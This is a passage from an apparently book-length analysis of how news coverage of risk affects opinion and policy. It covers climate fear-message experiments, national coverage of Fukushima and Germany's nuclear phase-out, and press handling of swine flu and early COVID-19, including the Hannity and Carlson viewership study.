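A much larger experiment suggests that fear can have opposite effects on different outcomes. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short exercises or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One exercise was a gloomy text with pictures of the consequences of climate change. Part of the text closely follows the opening of "The Uninhabitable Earth", so the experiment tested writing very like the kind Mann and Wallace-Wells had argued about.

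Afterwards, participants rated four statements about climate change, such as that it is a global emergency, on a scale from 0 to 100. Average belief was already high, at 85.7. The most effective exercise, which made climate change feel closer to home, raised belief by 2.3 points. Participants also rated nine statements about policies, and average support was 72.2. Writing a letter to a child who would read it in 2055 raised support the most, by 2.6 points. The gloomy text did less than these exercises on both measures. Among people whose belief in climate change was very low to moderate, it appeared to reduce support for climate policies.

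The gloomy text raised willingness to share a climate message by 12.1 percent compared with the control group, more than any other exercise did. Researchers asked participants who used social media whether they would post a statement that eating no meat or dairy at two meals out of three could cut food-related emissions by 60 percent. Willingness rose even among people who generally doubted climate change.

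The final task required effort. Participants could search up to eight pages of 60 numbers each for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each completed page. On average, people completed 5.2 pages. No exercise led to more trees than the passage from Dickens, and several, including the gloomy text, seemed to reduce the number.

Gloom may make people talk instead of act. Another possible explanation is that people ran out of patience, because the exercises that reduced tree planting were also the longest and took several minutes. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time in an exploratory analysis, five of the exercises increased tree planting, but the gloomy text was not among them, and some of the negative effects remained. The researchers suggest that vivid consequences may make planting a tree seem futile, but they did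 not test this.

Witte's model fits the sharing result fairly well. The post offered frightened participants a remedy, a figure for how well it worked and an easy way to pass it on, so it gave them efficacy information. The tree-planting result is harder to explain with the model. Researchers told participants that planting trees was one of the best ways to combat climate change, and everyone had already completed a practice page. Both response efficacy and self-efficacy should therefore have been fairly high, and the model barely accounts for boredom.

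These differences matter to newsrooms because editors can see how often people share a story but not what readers do afterwards. An editor who went by shares would have judged the gloomy text the best of the 11, even though it was a poor choice for getting trees planted.

### Support for a law

Support for a law is also a different outcome from personal behaviour. People who think giving up their own car is pointless may favour a carbon tax because it applies to their neighbours too. A story that makes individual effort seem futile could therefore reduce personal action and increase demand for regulation, or it could persuade readers that regulation is futile as well.

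People who supported climate policies in the 63-country study also tended to plant more trees, whichever exercise they had completed. This is evidence against the idea that supporting a law makes people feel excused from acting themselves. But the comparison is between different people, and a message can still increase one outcome without the other.

The effect of a climate message can depend on whether people write it or read it. In the 63-country study, writing to a future reader raised policy support more than any other exercise. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, instead had people read a factual climate report, an AI-generated letter from a person in the future, or a letter that seemed to come from their own future child. Both kinds of letter increased empathic concern for future generations but made good climate outcomes seem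 less likely. Neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations to an environmental charity. The experiments differed in other ways too, but news audiences are in the same position as the people who only read.

Voelkel and colleagues found a similar gap between opinions and costly behaviour. After the replications, they tested the ten most-cited climate messages on 13,544 Americans. None of the messages increased donations, though six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, with little difference between the parties.

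Small changes in opinion can matter when a vote is close. But average support for climate policies was already above the middle of the scale in every country that Vlasceanu and colleagues studied, so lack of public approval can't be the only obstacle to those policies. People also give up nothing by approving of a policy in a survey, so their answers don't show how they would vote if it raised the price of petrol. Neither large experiment measured what legislators did.

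### Adding remedies to the news

In *Threat Without Efficacy?* (2014), Sol Hart and Lauren Feldman studied efficacy information in climate coverage on American network television from 2005 to 2011. The programmes regularly covered the effects of climate change and actions against it, but seldom in the same broadcast. A viewer could easily see a report on a melting glacier one evening and a report on a dispute over an energy bill the next, without learning how the bill would affect the melting.

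In *Is There Any Hope?* (2018), the two researchers then gave Americans news stories whose text and pictures each emphasised either the causes and harms of climate change or actions against it. Text about actions increased hope and reduced fear and anger, and pictures of actions also increased hope. These effects were broadly similar for liberals and conservatives.

But people who felt more hope and people who felt more fear both supported climate policies more strongly, so a story about remedies may gain some support by raising hope and lose some by reducing fear. The link between these emotions and policy support is less certain than the stories' effect on the emotions, because Feldman and Hart could randomly assign the stories but not the emotions. The kind of person who becomes hopeful or frightened may support climate policy anyway.

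A more recent experiment, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), tested 17 ways to increase collective action on climate change, in the form of public, political and financial advocacy, among 31,324 US residents. The most consistently effective exercise emphasised that people can achieve something together and that taking part feels good (The Stanford Daily, *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds*, 2026). That message is close to the kind of response efficacy that climate change requires, since it concerns what a group can do. However, the exercises were short online tasks, some of which involved writing, and reporters can't assign these to readers. A reporter who emphasised the emotional rewards of activism would also be campaigning.

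A reporter can still explain what a proposed measure would do, how well it has worked elsewhere and who could adopt it. Sometimes that means reporting that a measure would achieve little. Bigsby and Albarracín's results suggest that a warning can still have an effect when it includes such doubts, although their evidence mostly concerns health.

### Repeated alarm

Most of these experiments tested a single message, but news audiences may see frightening stories about the same danger for years. Alarm fatigue occurs when people respond less strongly as warnings accumulate. It differs from news avoidance, in which people stop seeing the warnings, though each may lead to the other.

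Viewers in the New Haven experiments grew more concerned about defence over four days of stories about it, so a few days of repetition need not cause fatigue. But four days is short compared with decades of climate coverage, and the viewers could not change the channel.

Outside experiments, many people avoid the news. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, an international survey, 40 percent of respondents said they sometimes or often avoided it, up from 29 percent in 2017. The most common reason was its effect on their mood, and some said there was nothing they could do with the information. Avoiding news for these reasons resembles the fear control Witte described. The survey covered news of every kind, including war and politics, so it does not show that climate stories drove people away.

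Alarming coverage that raises concern more than calm coverage in an experiment could raise it less in practice if enough people avoid it. Suppose 100 people regularly read a newspaper's climate stories, and a calm series would raise each reader's concern by 2 points while an alarming one would raise it by 3. In an experiment that required everyone to read, the alarming series would do better. If 20 of the 100 stopped reading because of it, its total gain would still be larger, at 240 points against 200, but if 40 stopped, it would fall to 180. The calm series does better once more than a third of the readers leave, and researchers can't learn how many would leave from an experiment in which nobody can stop reading.

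## Fukushima, 2011: one accident, different national coverage

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off north-eastern Japan caused a tsunami that killed about 18,000 people. The tsunami also flooded the backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactor cores melted without cooling. Television cameras filmed hydrogen explosions that tore reactor buildings apart. The government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave, and roughly 160,000 people eventually left their homes.

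Viewers in Germany, Switzerland, France and Britain saw the same explosions from about the same distance, but their governments reacted differently. Germany closed eight reactors at once and set dates for closing the other nine. Switzerland kept its reactors running but decided not to replace them. France and Britain kept nuclear power, and Britain went on planning new plants. News coverage varied across the four countries in roughly the same order as their policies, but the influence of the press is hard to separate from that of the very different arguments the countries had had about nuclear power before 2011.

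### The same accident in four countries

In *Framing Fukushima*, Kepplinger and Lemke (2014) compared two national newspapers and two television news programmes in each country during the month after the earthquake. One newspaper in each pair leaned right and the other left, as with the *Times* and the *Guardian* in Britain. The table combines newspaper and television items, and an item could count in more than one of the last three rows.

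| Number of news items | Germany | Switzerland | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly about the tsunami | 110 | 88 | 74 | 100 |
| Mainly about the reactor accident | 359 | 354 | 244 | 200 |
| Discussing nuclear power at home | 291 | 141 | 66 | 20 |
| Raising a phase-out or temporary shutdown at home | 249 | 106 | 25 | 10 |
| Raising the case for keeping existing plants | 106 | 58 | 31 | 12 |

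The reactors got at least twice as much coverage as the tsunami in every country, although the tsunami killed far more people. This was partly because the tsunami was over within hours, while nobody knew for weeks how the reactor accident would end.

The countries differed most in how often their outlets connected the accident to their own reactors. Swiss outlets ran almost as many items about the accident as German outlets, but only half as many about nuclear power at home. British outlets ran more than half as many items as German outlets about the accident, but only about a fifteenth as many about domestic plants. Statements about phasing out nuclear power followed a similar pattern. German outlets carried 109 in favour and 14 against, while French outlets carried 12 in favour and 18 against.

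British and German newspapers presented nuclear power as about equally risky. Of the statements British newspapers printed about the size of its risks, 60 percent called the risks large, compared with 58 percent in Germany, 68 percent in Switzerland and 44 percent in France. But German readers were much more likely to find a story about what the accident meant for a power station near them, a difference that would not show up in a study that measured only how alarming the newspapers were.

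According to a summary by the European Journalism Observatory, 90 percent of the analysed items discussed a phase-out or a moratorium. In the tables, the share is close to that only for German items about domestic nuclear power, at 86 percent.

Kepplinger and Lemke also looked at whom reporters quoted, using a larger set of newspapers and magazines. Where an outlet's opinion pieces were more hostile to nuclear power, its news stories quoted more politicians and experts who opposed it and drew more conclusions for domestic plants. Outlets that favoured nuclear power did the reverse. Kepplinger and Lemke conclude that most of the journalists behaved like activists. The correlation is good evidence that an outlet's opinions and its choice of experts went together, but not of why. A reporter who sincerely thinks a danger is serious will probably also think the people warning about it are worth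 quoting. The evidence on opinions is also weaker than the counts of topics, because coders agreed on 69 percent of codes for statements and 86 percent for topics.

German reporters also had more domestic news to cover. Their government suspended its nuclear policy three days after the tsunami, and a state election followed within two weeks. Reporters in Paris and London had no comparable decisions to write about.

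German and French coverage of nuclear power had differed since at least 1986. Kepplinger and Lemke describe an earlier study that compared publications in the two countries after that year's explosion at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union. Apart from a small part of Bavaria, the two countries received similar fallout. In the German publications, 39 percent of statements about nuclear power concerned German plants, while only 15 percent in the French publications concerned French plants. German newspapers and magazines had been mostly critical of nuclear power since 1974, five years before Three Mile Island, so in 2011 German journalists presented Fukushima as part of an argument their readers already knew.

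### Germany's second phase-out

In 2000 a German government of Social Democrats and Greens decided to phase out nuclear power by about 2021. Christian Democrats and Free Democrats won the September 2009 election and later decided to let reactors run an average of 12 years longer. *Individual Media Effects on Attitudes towards Nuclear Power before Fukushima* (Arlt, 2013) dates that decision to September 2010.

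The extension was unpopular even before the accident. Wolling and Arlt (2014), in *Fukushima und die Folgen*, cite a poll from March 2010 in which 44 percent of Germans supported nuclear power and 37 percent opposed it. Only 31 percent thought the planned extension was a good idea, while 43 percent did not. When the question mentioned that the extra revenue would support renewable energy, approval rose to 46 percent.

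On March 14, 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension for three months. The government then took the seven oldest reactors offline, and an eighth was already idle. On March 27 her party lost power in Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for nearly 58 years, and the Greens then led the new state government. *Nuclear phase-out* (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, 2025) reports that parliament approved the new phase-out on June 30 with broad cross-party support. The phase-out closed the eight reactors permanently and required the other nine to close by the end of 2022. During the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the government let the last three run until April 15, 2023.

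Germany had thus returned to roughly the phase-out date it had chosen in 2000. Hartwig and Tkach-Kawasaki (2019), in *Identifying the ‘Fukushima Effect’ in Germany through policy actors’ responses*, write that public discourse created the impression that Fukushima had prompted the *Energiewende*, Germany's shift to renewable energy. But Germany had adopted its first phase-out and its main law subsidising renewable power about ten years before the accident.

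### How coverage and opinion changed

Wolling and Arlt had an unusual advantage in studying the accident's effect because they had already surveyed people about nuclear power in the summer of 2010. They surveyed the same people again in May and June 2011. The 341 who answered both times lived in Thuringia, an eastern German state with no nuclear power station. They also analysed coverage of German nuclear policy in seven newspapers and television programmes, using 259 items from the eight weeks before the 2010 vote and 243 from the two months after the accident.

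The share of items that discussed risk or safety rose from 36 to 59 percent, while the share that discussed economics fell from 73 to 52 percent. The governing parties' statements changed most. In 2010, only 4 percent of them opposed longer use of nuclear power. In 2011, 75 percent favoured a phase-out. The two measures differ slightly, but not enough to explain such a large change. The nuclear industry hardly changed its position, but it now had few allies.

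People quoted in the news also gave reasons less often. Half of the statements for or against nuclear power included an argument in 2010, compared with about a third in 2011. Under indexing, coverage should narrow when the main parties agree, and here it did. The governing parties had argued for nuclear power in 2010, and once they changed sides, few prominent politicians were left to defend it.

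Public opinion changed much less than news coverage did. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average rating of nuclear risk rose from 2.7 to 3.0, and the belief that other energy sources could replace nuclear power rose from 2.7 to 2.9. About 35 percent of people saw more risk than before, 11 percent saw less, and the rest saw about the same. Wolling and Arlt consider the change modest, given that every outlet covered the subject heavily and shifted its coverage in the same direction, which made conditions close to ideal for a media effect.

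Wolling and Arlt attribute the change in opinion to the coverage, partly because the change hardly depended on people's politics or on how much news they followed. They reason that if all outlets report much the same thing, their audiences should change in much the same way. But the same pattern would appear if people had reacted to the bare fact of the accident, which even the calmest report would have conveyed. People may also have reacted to Merkel's reversal on nuclear power, a strong party cue for her supporters. The study had no comparison group that learned of the accident from different coverage, so it can't separate these explanations.

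International comparisons suggest that the accident alone explains little of the change in public opinion. Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2019), in *The Fukushima Accident and Public Perceptions About Nuclear Power Around the Globe*, tested a model that treats such changes as a direct effect of the accident. Across more than 23 countries, the model explained little beyond the role of a country's dependence on nuclear power.

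### Did the coverage cause the policy?

Coverage in the days after the accident had little time to change policy by changing public opinion. German newspapers ran more than ten items about domestic nuclear power on March 14, and Merkel announced the moratorium that same day, before polls could show how voters had reacted to those stories. She may well have acted on what she expected voters to think, with an election 13 days away in a state with four reactors. Coverage could have strengthened that expectation, but decades of protest and an unpopular extension had already given her reason to hold it.

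Kepplinger and Lemke think the government probably meant the moratorium to calm the debate, but find that it intensified the debate instead. The moratorium encouraged anti-nuclear groups, which gave reporters more to cover. By the time parliament voted in June, the press had been reporting for months on a reversal the government itself had started.

The best case for media influence rests on a much longer period. According to Kepplinger and Lemke, German journalists turned against nuclear power in the early 1970s, politicians followed them later, and public opinion followed the trend in coverage by about a year. If the coverage caused these shifts, newspapers helped create the opposition that Merkel faced in 2011. The order of events supports this but doesn't prove it, because the anti-nuclear movement was growing in the same years and could have influenced all three groups.

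Four countries are also too few to separate the effect of news coverage from the effect of each country's earlier nuclear politics. Germany had the most coverage of domestic reactors and the longest political conflict over them. In 1990, Swiss voters had approved a ten-year halt to new construction but rejected a phase-out. Neither France nor Britain had a comparable national dispute. Any of these differences could explain both the coverage and the government decisions.

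Van Hoeve's *After the Fukushima Dust Settled* contrasts Germany's reversal with the minor reactions in Belgium and France. Germany's policy changed so abruptly partly because its government had just extended the use of nuclear power, despite an earlier decision to leave it. Belgium had also decided to leave nuclear power, but its 2003 phase-out law was still in force, so its government had no recent extension to take back.

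The coverage most plausibly made an existing conflict urgent and the 2010 policy harder to defend. A month of stories is much less likely to have turned a public that was content with nuclear power against it.

### Cold homes and evacuation in Japan

Japan's other reactors shut down one by one for inspection, and local opposition and new safety checks kept them from restarting. By May 2012 none was running. Two later restarted for about a year, but nearly all of Japan's replacement power came from imported gas, oil and coal. Electricity prices rose, especially in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power.

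In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) used these price increases to estimate how the shutdown affected health. They found that people used less electricity when it cost more and that deaths rose during very cold weather, probably because some people heated their homes less. They estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28 percent of the population. If the rest of the country had the same death rate from this cause, the total would be about 4,600.

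Neidell and colleagues concluded that higher electricity prices had killed more people than the accident itself. Whether that is right depends on which deaths are attributed to the accident. Radiation killed few people, if any, but dozens of patients died when crews evacuated them from hospitals and care homes, some after hours on buses without medical care. Fukushima prefecture has certified more than 2,300 disaster-related deaths, mostly of older people, though some resulted from the earthquake and tsunami rather than the nuclear accident. If most of the certified deaths are attributed to the accident, its death toll is higher than the figure for higher prices in the 21 cities but lower than the nationwide figure.

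The price estimate is also uncertain, because the government and utilities urged people to save electricity, often most strongly where nuclear plants had supplied much of it. Some people may have turned off heaters because of those appeals rather than the price. The government could also have reduced the danger without restarting a reactor, for example by subsidising heating for older people. The title of the revised 2021 version dropped the warning about the precautionary principle. The result is a serious reason to count the effects of a shutdown, but it doesn't establish that Japan should have kept every reactor running before anyone had checked whether each one could survive a tsunami.

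The evacuation, too, was meant to protect people from one danger but created another. As at Three Mile Island, officials gave the first orders without knowing how much radiation would escape. Leaving was a reasonable precaution for many healthy families, but frail patients who needed constant care would probably have been in less danger if they had stayed indoors until a hospital could arrange safe transport.

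### Coal and air pollution in Germany

The best-known estimate of the effects of Germany's reactor closures is by the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha. They used machine learning and hourly power plant data to predict how much each plant would have produced if the closed reactors had kept running, then compared the prediction with actual output. According to the Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*, they found that the closures raised output from fossil fuel plants by about 15 percent, electricity imports by 37 percent and wholesale prices by 4 percent. The higher prices cost consumers an estimated $1.6 billion a year.

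Air pollution accounted for much more of the cost. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reports that the economists' 2019 working paper put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year, including $8.7 billion from local air pollution. If nearly all of that pollution cost reflects deaths, it works out to about $7.9 million per death. A lower value per death would reduce the estimated cost without changing the number of deaths. The death toll is estimated from models of how pollution affects mortality, since no doctor can identify a particular patient who would have lived if a reactor had stayed open. Loiacono and colleagues cite the later range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

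Supporters of the phase-out say that it removed the risk of a catastrophic accident, reduced the amount of radioactive waste and encouraged investment in renewable energy. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* reports the economists' view that voters need to hear how accident risk and waste disposal compare with the costs of climate change and air pollution. As a rough calculation, if a severe accident in Germany would cost €400 billion, the closed reactors would need to have had one every 50 to 133 years for accident risk alone to justify a phase-out costing €3 billion to €8 billion a year. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, with severe accidents at three sites. At that rate, eight reactors would have one about every 600 years. A person who thinks German reactors were unusually dangerous, or who gives extra weight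 to losing a whole region, could still favour closing them, but the benefits would have to be much larger than the historical accident rate suggests.

Renewable energy makes the dispute harder to settle. Loiacono and colleagues compared Germany's carbon dioxide emissions from coal, oil and gas with those of a "synthetic" Germany, a weighted average of other European countries that produced nuclear power. Emissions fell in both, but at first they fell more slowly in the real Germany. The gap began to close around 2017 and had disappeared by 2023, which the researchers attribute mainly to faster growth in renewables. An earlier study applied a similar method to total emissions up to 2019 and found a lasting increase.

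The phase-out may still have been raising emissions as the gap closed, because Germany could in principle have built the same wind and solar plants, kept its reactors and burned less coal. The method also assumes that German policy did not affect emissions in the comparison countries. If Germany imported more electricity and exported less, some of those countries probably burned more fuel, which would make the gap understate the phase-out's effect. The more of the growth in renewables that would have happened anyway, the more the phase-out would have added to emissions.

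Campaigners tend to choose assumptions that support their position. WePlanet (2026), a pro-nuclear group, blames the phase-out for 24,000 premature deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Its calculation assumes that fossil fuels, almost entirely coal, replaced the lost power up to 2023, although Jarvis and his co-authors found that imports replaced part of it. On the other side, Brussels Signal's *Former German finance minister claims nuclear phase-out has not harmed the country* (2026) reports a defence of the policy alongside research suggesting that the power sector's emissions would be about half as high if the reactors operating in 2010 were still running.

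### The danger that replaced the reactors

Vivid coverage of one hazard can hide the hazard of whatever replaces it. A reactor building explodes at a known time in front of cameras, while the people killed by running a coal plant for a few more hours each day die of heart and lung disease in ordinary hospitals. Reporters can easily cover the explosion as news, but to cover the coal deaths they need a researcher's estimate. Jarvis and his co-authors published theirs more than eight years after the moratorium.

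German coverage did mention replacements for nuclear power. Kepplinger and Lemke found 107 items about what a phase-out would require, such as wind farms, gas plants or coal plants, and 46 of them mentioned coal. Seventy-one of the 107 gave no information about costs. They interpret this as an implicit message to leave nuclear power at any price, which goes too far, because one article can leave out what another explains. They counted statements about how high the costs would be, but did not report how many items mentioned deaths from air pollution. Most of the items about replacements did leave out a major consideration, but the figures don't show how often readers learned that coal was dangerous.

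A story about closing a reactor could have given readers the missing comparison by naming the power plants that would run more and estimating how many people their pollution was likely to kill. This might have led readers to ask why Germany was closing its reactors before its coal plants, which a 2020 law allows to run until 2038, though it would not have settled the argument in favour of nuclear power.

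## Swine flu and COVID-19: false alarm and late alarm

The danger of a new virus is harder to see than the reactor building explosions at Fukushima. Doctors see the patients who become seriously ill but miss most of those who recover at home. If 50 people have died and laboratories have confirmed 1,000 infections, the virus seems to kill 5 percent of the people it infects. If another 99,000 people were infected but never tested, it kills 0.05 percent. Early figures can also be too low, because some patients counted as survivors will later die. Reporters had to work with both kinds of error during swine flu in 2009 and COVID-19 in 2020. Critics later accused them of frightening people about a mild disease in 2009, and accused many of them of having been too calm in 2020.

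### The swine flu charge

Mexico reported a new strain of influenza, H1N1, in April 2009, and by April 27 laboratories had confirmed cases in Europe. Within days the World Health Organization (WHO) raised its pandemic alert by two levels, and on June 11 it declared the first influenza pandemic in more than 40 years. Several governments ordered enough vaccine for most of their citizens. But most patients had a mild illness. Researchers later estimated that the virus killed about 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year, which is similar to the death toll of ordinary seasonal flu. However, about 80 percent of those who died were under 65, whereas seasonal flu mostly kills older people.

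In its June 2010 resolution *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members come from national parliaments, accused WHO and European health authorities of wasting large sums of public money and causing "unjustified fears". According to AFP's *Council of Europe calls for WHO flu handling probe* (2010), the Assembly also wrote that WHO had "vastly overrated" the pandemic's seriousness, and complained that WHO's secrecy had raised suspicions about the influence of drug companies.

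Part of the dispute was about the word "pandemic". Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination in WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010) reports that critics accused WHO of removing references to severity from its guidelines in April 2009, which WHO denied. Officially, a new influenza virus caused a pandemic if it spread widely enough, even if it killed few people. But a page on WHO's website had described pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths, until WHO changed the page without explanation. A newspaper could report the pandemic declaration accurately and still lead readers to expect a huge death toll.

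WHO asked a committee of outside experts, chaired by Harvey Fineberg of the US Institute of Medicine, to review its performance. Infection Control Today's *Review Committee Supports WHO's Pandemic Response* reports that the committee found shortcomings but no evidence of malfeasance, and concluded that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic. In its 2011 report, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies*, the committee also criticised WHO for having no consistent way to describe the pandemic's severity. Neither body was an ideal judge, because WHO had convened the committee and the Assembly already knew how the pandemic had turned out when it assessed decisions made a year earlier. Both also focused more on health authorities than on the press.

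### What the swine flu coverage contained

In *Swine flu and hype*, Klemm, Das and Hartmann (2016) reviewed content analyses of H1N1 news from around the world to test whether the press had dramatised the pandemic. They found two signs of dramatisation, a very large volume of coverage and an emphasis on the threat at the expense of advice on self-protection. The studies contradicted one another on a third sign, an alarming tone.

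*Pandemic Public Health Paradox* (Reintjes, Das and colleagues, 2016) gives figures from three of those studies. One classed 70 percent of European articles from the first week as factual, and another classed 83 percent of British articles as factual or neutral. But a Dutch study found alarming frames in 74 percent of messages. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because a report that WHO expects a pandemic is neutral in tone but alarming in content. One coder could correctly mark it as factual and another as alarming.

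Vasterman and Ruigrok (2013) also compared Dutch journalists with the people they quoted. In newspaper and television coverage from April to December 2009, they found that experts and public health officials had about the same share of alarming messages as the media. Dutch reporters therefore seem to have passed on their sources' alarm without adding much to it. They still bear some responsibility, because they chose which experts to call and how many stories to run. But a reporter who had checked a frightening claim with another health official would often have heard the same thing, as the Associated Press did when it checked with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about the hydrogen bubble at Three Mile Island.

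Coverage was also badly timed. Reintjes and colleagues compared news coverage with infections and deaths in the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Spain and Britain. In all five countries, coverage peaked in the week of April 27, when WHO raised its alert, and then fell quickly, but most of the deaths came in the autumn. The first death from a disease gets more coverage than later ones, even though readers are more likely to catch the disease by the time the later deaths occur.

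German cases peaked in November. In a survey at the end of that month, 69 percent of Germans thought they were unlikely to be infected, and 62 percent said they were unlikely to get vaccinated. Only 8 percent of the population eventually got vaccinated. Reintjes and colleagues suggest that people's sense of risk may have followed the news instead of the epidemic. Their comparison of curves can't establish this, since Germans may also have distrusted the vaccine or seen friends recover within a week. Still, editors who wanted to help readers protect themselves would have run less coverage in April and more in October, when vaccination began.

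The charge of hype is therefore partly right. Coverage was enormous and emphasised the threat, but there is little evidence that journalists invented it, and in April 2009 they could not have known that the virus would be mild.

### The flu comparison in early 2020

In January 2020, as a new coronavirus spread in Wuhan, China, many journalists and doctors compared it with seasonal flu to keep it in proportion. On February 1, a *Washington Post* headline called flu "a much bigger threat than coronavirus, for now". The United States had fewer than ten confirmed cases of the new disease and no confirmed deaths, while flu had killed an estimated 10,000 Americans that season. The headline was correct about the harm so far.

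The comparison with flu was nearly useless as a guide to the next few months. Flu kills a roughly predictable number of people each winter, whereas an uncontrolled new virus can multiply in a population with no immunity. On January 29, Chinese researchers had published an estimate in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that early cases in Wuhan doubled every 7.4 days. At that rate, an outbreak grows about 17-fold in a month and 275-fold in two. Any reporter could have included this estimate on February 1, with the caveat that it came from a few hundred patients in one city.

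The experts who reassured the public had reasons for doing so. In 2003 health authorities had stopped SARS, a related and deadlier virus, after about 8,000 cases. In February 2020 researchers did not yet know how often people without symptoms passed on the new virus. *Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022) notes that for much of that month politicians and news outlets across the political spectrum suggested that the outbreak would probably be contained. Anthony Fauci, who directed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, suggested the same. But American laboratories had tested very few people, so the low number of confirmed cases was weak evidence that the virus was not spreading.

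In the last week of February, senior government scientists gave different impressions of the risk from COVID-19. On February 25, Nancy Messonnier of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told reporters that spread within the United States was a question of when, not if, and that disruption to daily life might be severe. Four days later, Fauci said on television that nobody needed to change their daily habits yet, but that this could change. The statements were compatible, because Fauci was describing the present risk and Messonnier the future one. A reporter who quoted only the first half of Fauci's answer would have left out his warning that the risk could change.

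There was also little coverage until March. Hart, Chinn and Soroka (2020) examined major American newspapers and the three broadcast networks in *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage*. Before early March, 10 percent or fewer of daily stories focused on COVID-19. By the middle of the month, more than 40 percent did.

By March 10, Italy had ordered its entire population to stay at home and its northern hospitals were overwhelmed, which made the same comparison with flu much harder to defend than it had been on February 1. Yet, according to Inter Press Service's *Fox News hosts have measurable effect on COVID cases, study finds*, the Fox News host Sean Hannity spent the first two weeks of March comparing the virus with the annual deaths from flu, car crashes and shootings.

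### Two hosts on one channel

Another Fox host, Tucker Carlson, had been warning about the virus since January, so Bursztyn and colleagues could compare his audience with Hannity's. Such comparisons are usually difficult because people choose programmes that suit their politics. But *Hannity* and *Tucker Carlson Tonight* ran one after the other on the same conservative channel, and each had about four million viewers. The researchers also used software to compare the topics and wording of transcripts, and found that the two programmes had been very similar in 2019.

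Carlson devoted much of his January 28 programme to the virus and returned to it throughout February. Hannity barely mentioned it until the end of that month, then accused Democrats of exaggerating it to hurt President Trump. The researchers paid people to read transcripts of seven evening Fox programmes. Five readers judged whether each episode indicated that the virus would kill or seriously sicken many Americans, or already had. Carlson's programme scored highest for almost the whole period, and Hannity's scored lowest until he changed his position in mid-March. Carlson was not generally reliable, however, and later gave airtime to a virologist who alleged that the Chinese Communist Party had created the virus as a weapon.

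The researchers then surveyed 1,045 Republican Fox viewers aged 55 or older on April 3. Hannity's viewers said they had begun taking precautions, such as washing their hands more or avoiding crowds, four to five days later than viewers of other Fox programmes, while Carlson's viewers said they had begun three to four days earlier than viewers of other Fox programmes. Respondents gave these dates from memory, and people who didn't want to worry about the virus may already have preferred Hannity.

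To look for effects on health, Bursztyn and colleagues used audience ratings to calculate how far Hannity's share of households exceeded Carlson's in each of 204 local television markets in January and February. They compared this gap with COVID-19 deaths in each county, controlling for age, income, population density, health care, voting and Fox's general popularity. Where the gap was one standard deviation larger, deaths were 2 percent higher on March 21, 4 percent higher on March 28 and 9 percent higher on April 11.

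Counties that preferred Hannity might still have differed in some way the controls missed, so the researchers looked for differences in his audience that were unrelated to a preference for him. Suppose that in each of two towns, ten more households in every hundred watch television during Hannity's hour than in neighbouring towns, perhaps because people there eat later. If Fox has 30 percent of the audience in the first town and 10 percent in the second, about three of those ten households would watch Hannity in the first and about one in the second.

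To predict the gap between Hannity's and Carlson's audiences in each market, the researchers multiplied the share of households watching something other than Fox during Hannity's hour by Fox's share of the audience outside the two programmes' hours. They controlled for each share separately, so neither a local preference for late television nor Fox's popularity could produce the result alone. By this method, a gap one standard deviation larger raised deaths by 26 percent on March 28 and 38 percent on April 4. The estimate for April 11 was 33 percent, but the evidence for it was weaker.

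The order of events supports this interpretation. The programmes differed most in mid-February, their viewers' precautions differed most around the start of March, and the effect on cases peaked in mid-March. The effect on deaths followed about two weeks later. A permanent difference between counties would not easily explain why the effect on cases rose and then faded after Hannity changed his position.

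The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The second method's estimate for March 28 is more than six times as large as the first's. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that the first may be too low, partly because ratings measure audiences imprecisely, and they treat it as a plausible lower bound. The second method also assumes that late viewing changed the audiences of these two programmes without changing what else people watched on Fox. Many counties had no deaths in March, so the researchers analysed the logarithm of one plus the number of deaths. A percentage increase has no clear meaning for a county that goes from zero deaths to one. The researchers report that their results do not depend on the zeros, but the 26 percent estimate is not a count of additional deaths.

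They also have little direct evidence of how Hannity's programme would have caused more deaths. In one set of phone location data, the share of people staying at home fell by at most 0.8 percentage points, and a second set showed no statistically significant effect. Changes in hand washing and distancing could account for more of the deaths, but phones don't record them.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether people use opinion programmes to find out facts. In December 2020 they offered about 1,000 regular viewers of Fox and its liberal rival MSNBC a gift card for correctly guessing a statistic, such as the unemployment rate or the number of COVID-19 cases on a past date. Before guessing, viewers could choose a clip from one of four programmes. About 75 percent of Fox viewers and 60 percent of MSNBC viewers chose an opinion programme over straight news, and raising the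 prize from $10 to $100 made no difference. Both networks have argued in court that viewers should not take such hosts literally.

### Channel numbers

Other researchers studied Fox as a whole, using channel numbers in cable line-ups as a natural experiment. Cable companies had assigned the numbers long before COVID-19, so the virus could not have influenced their choices.

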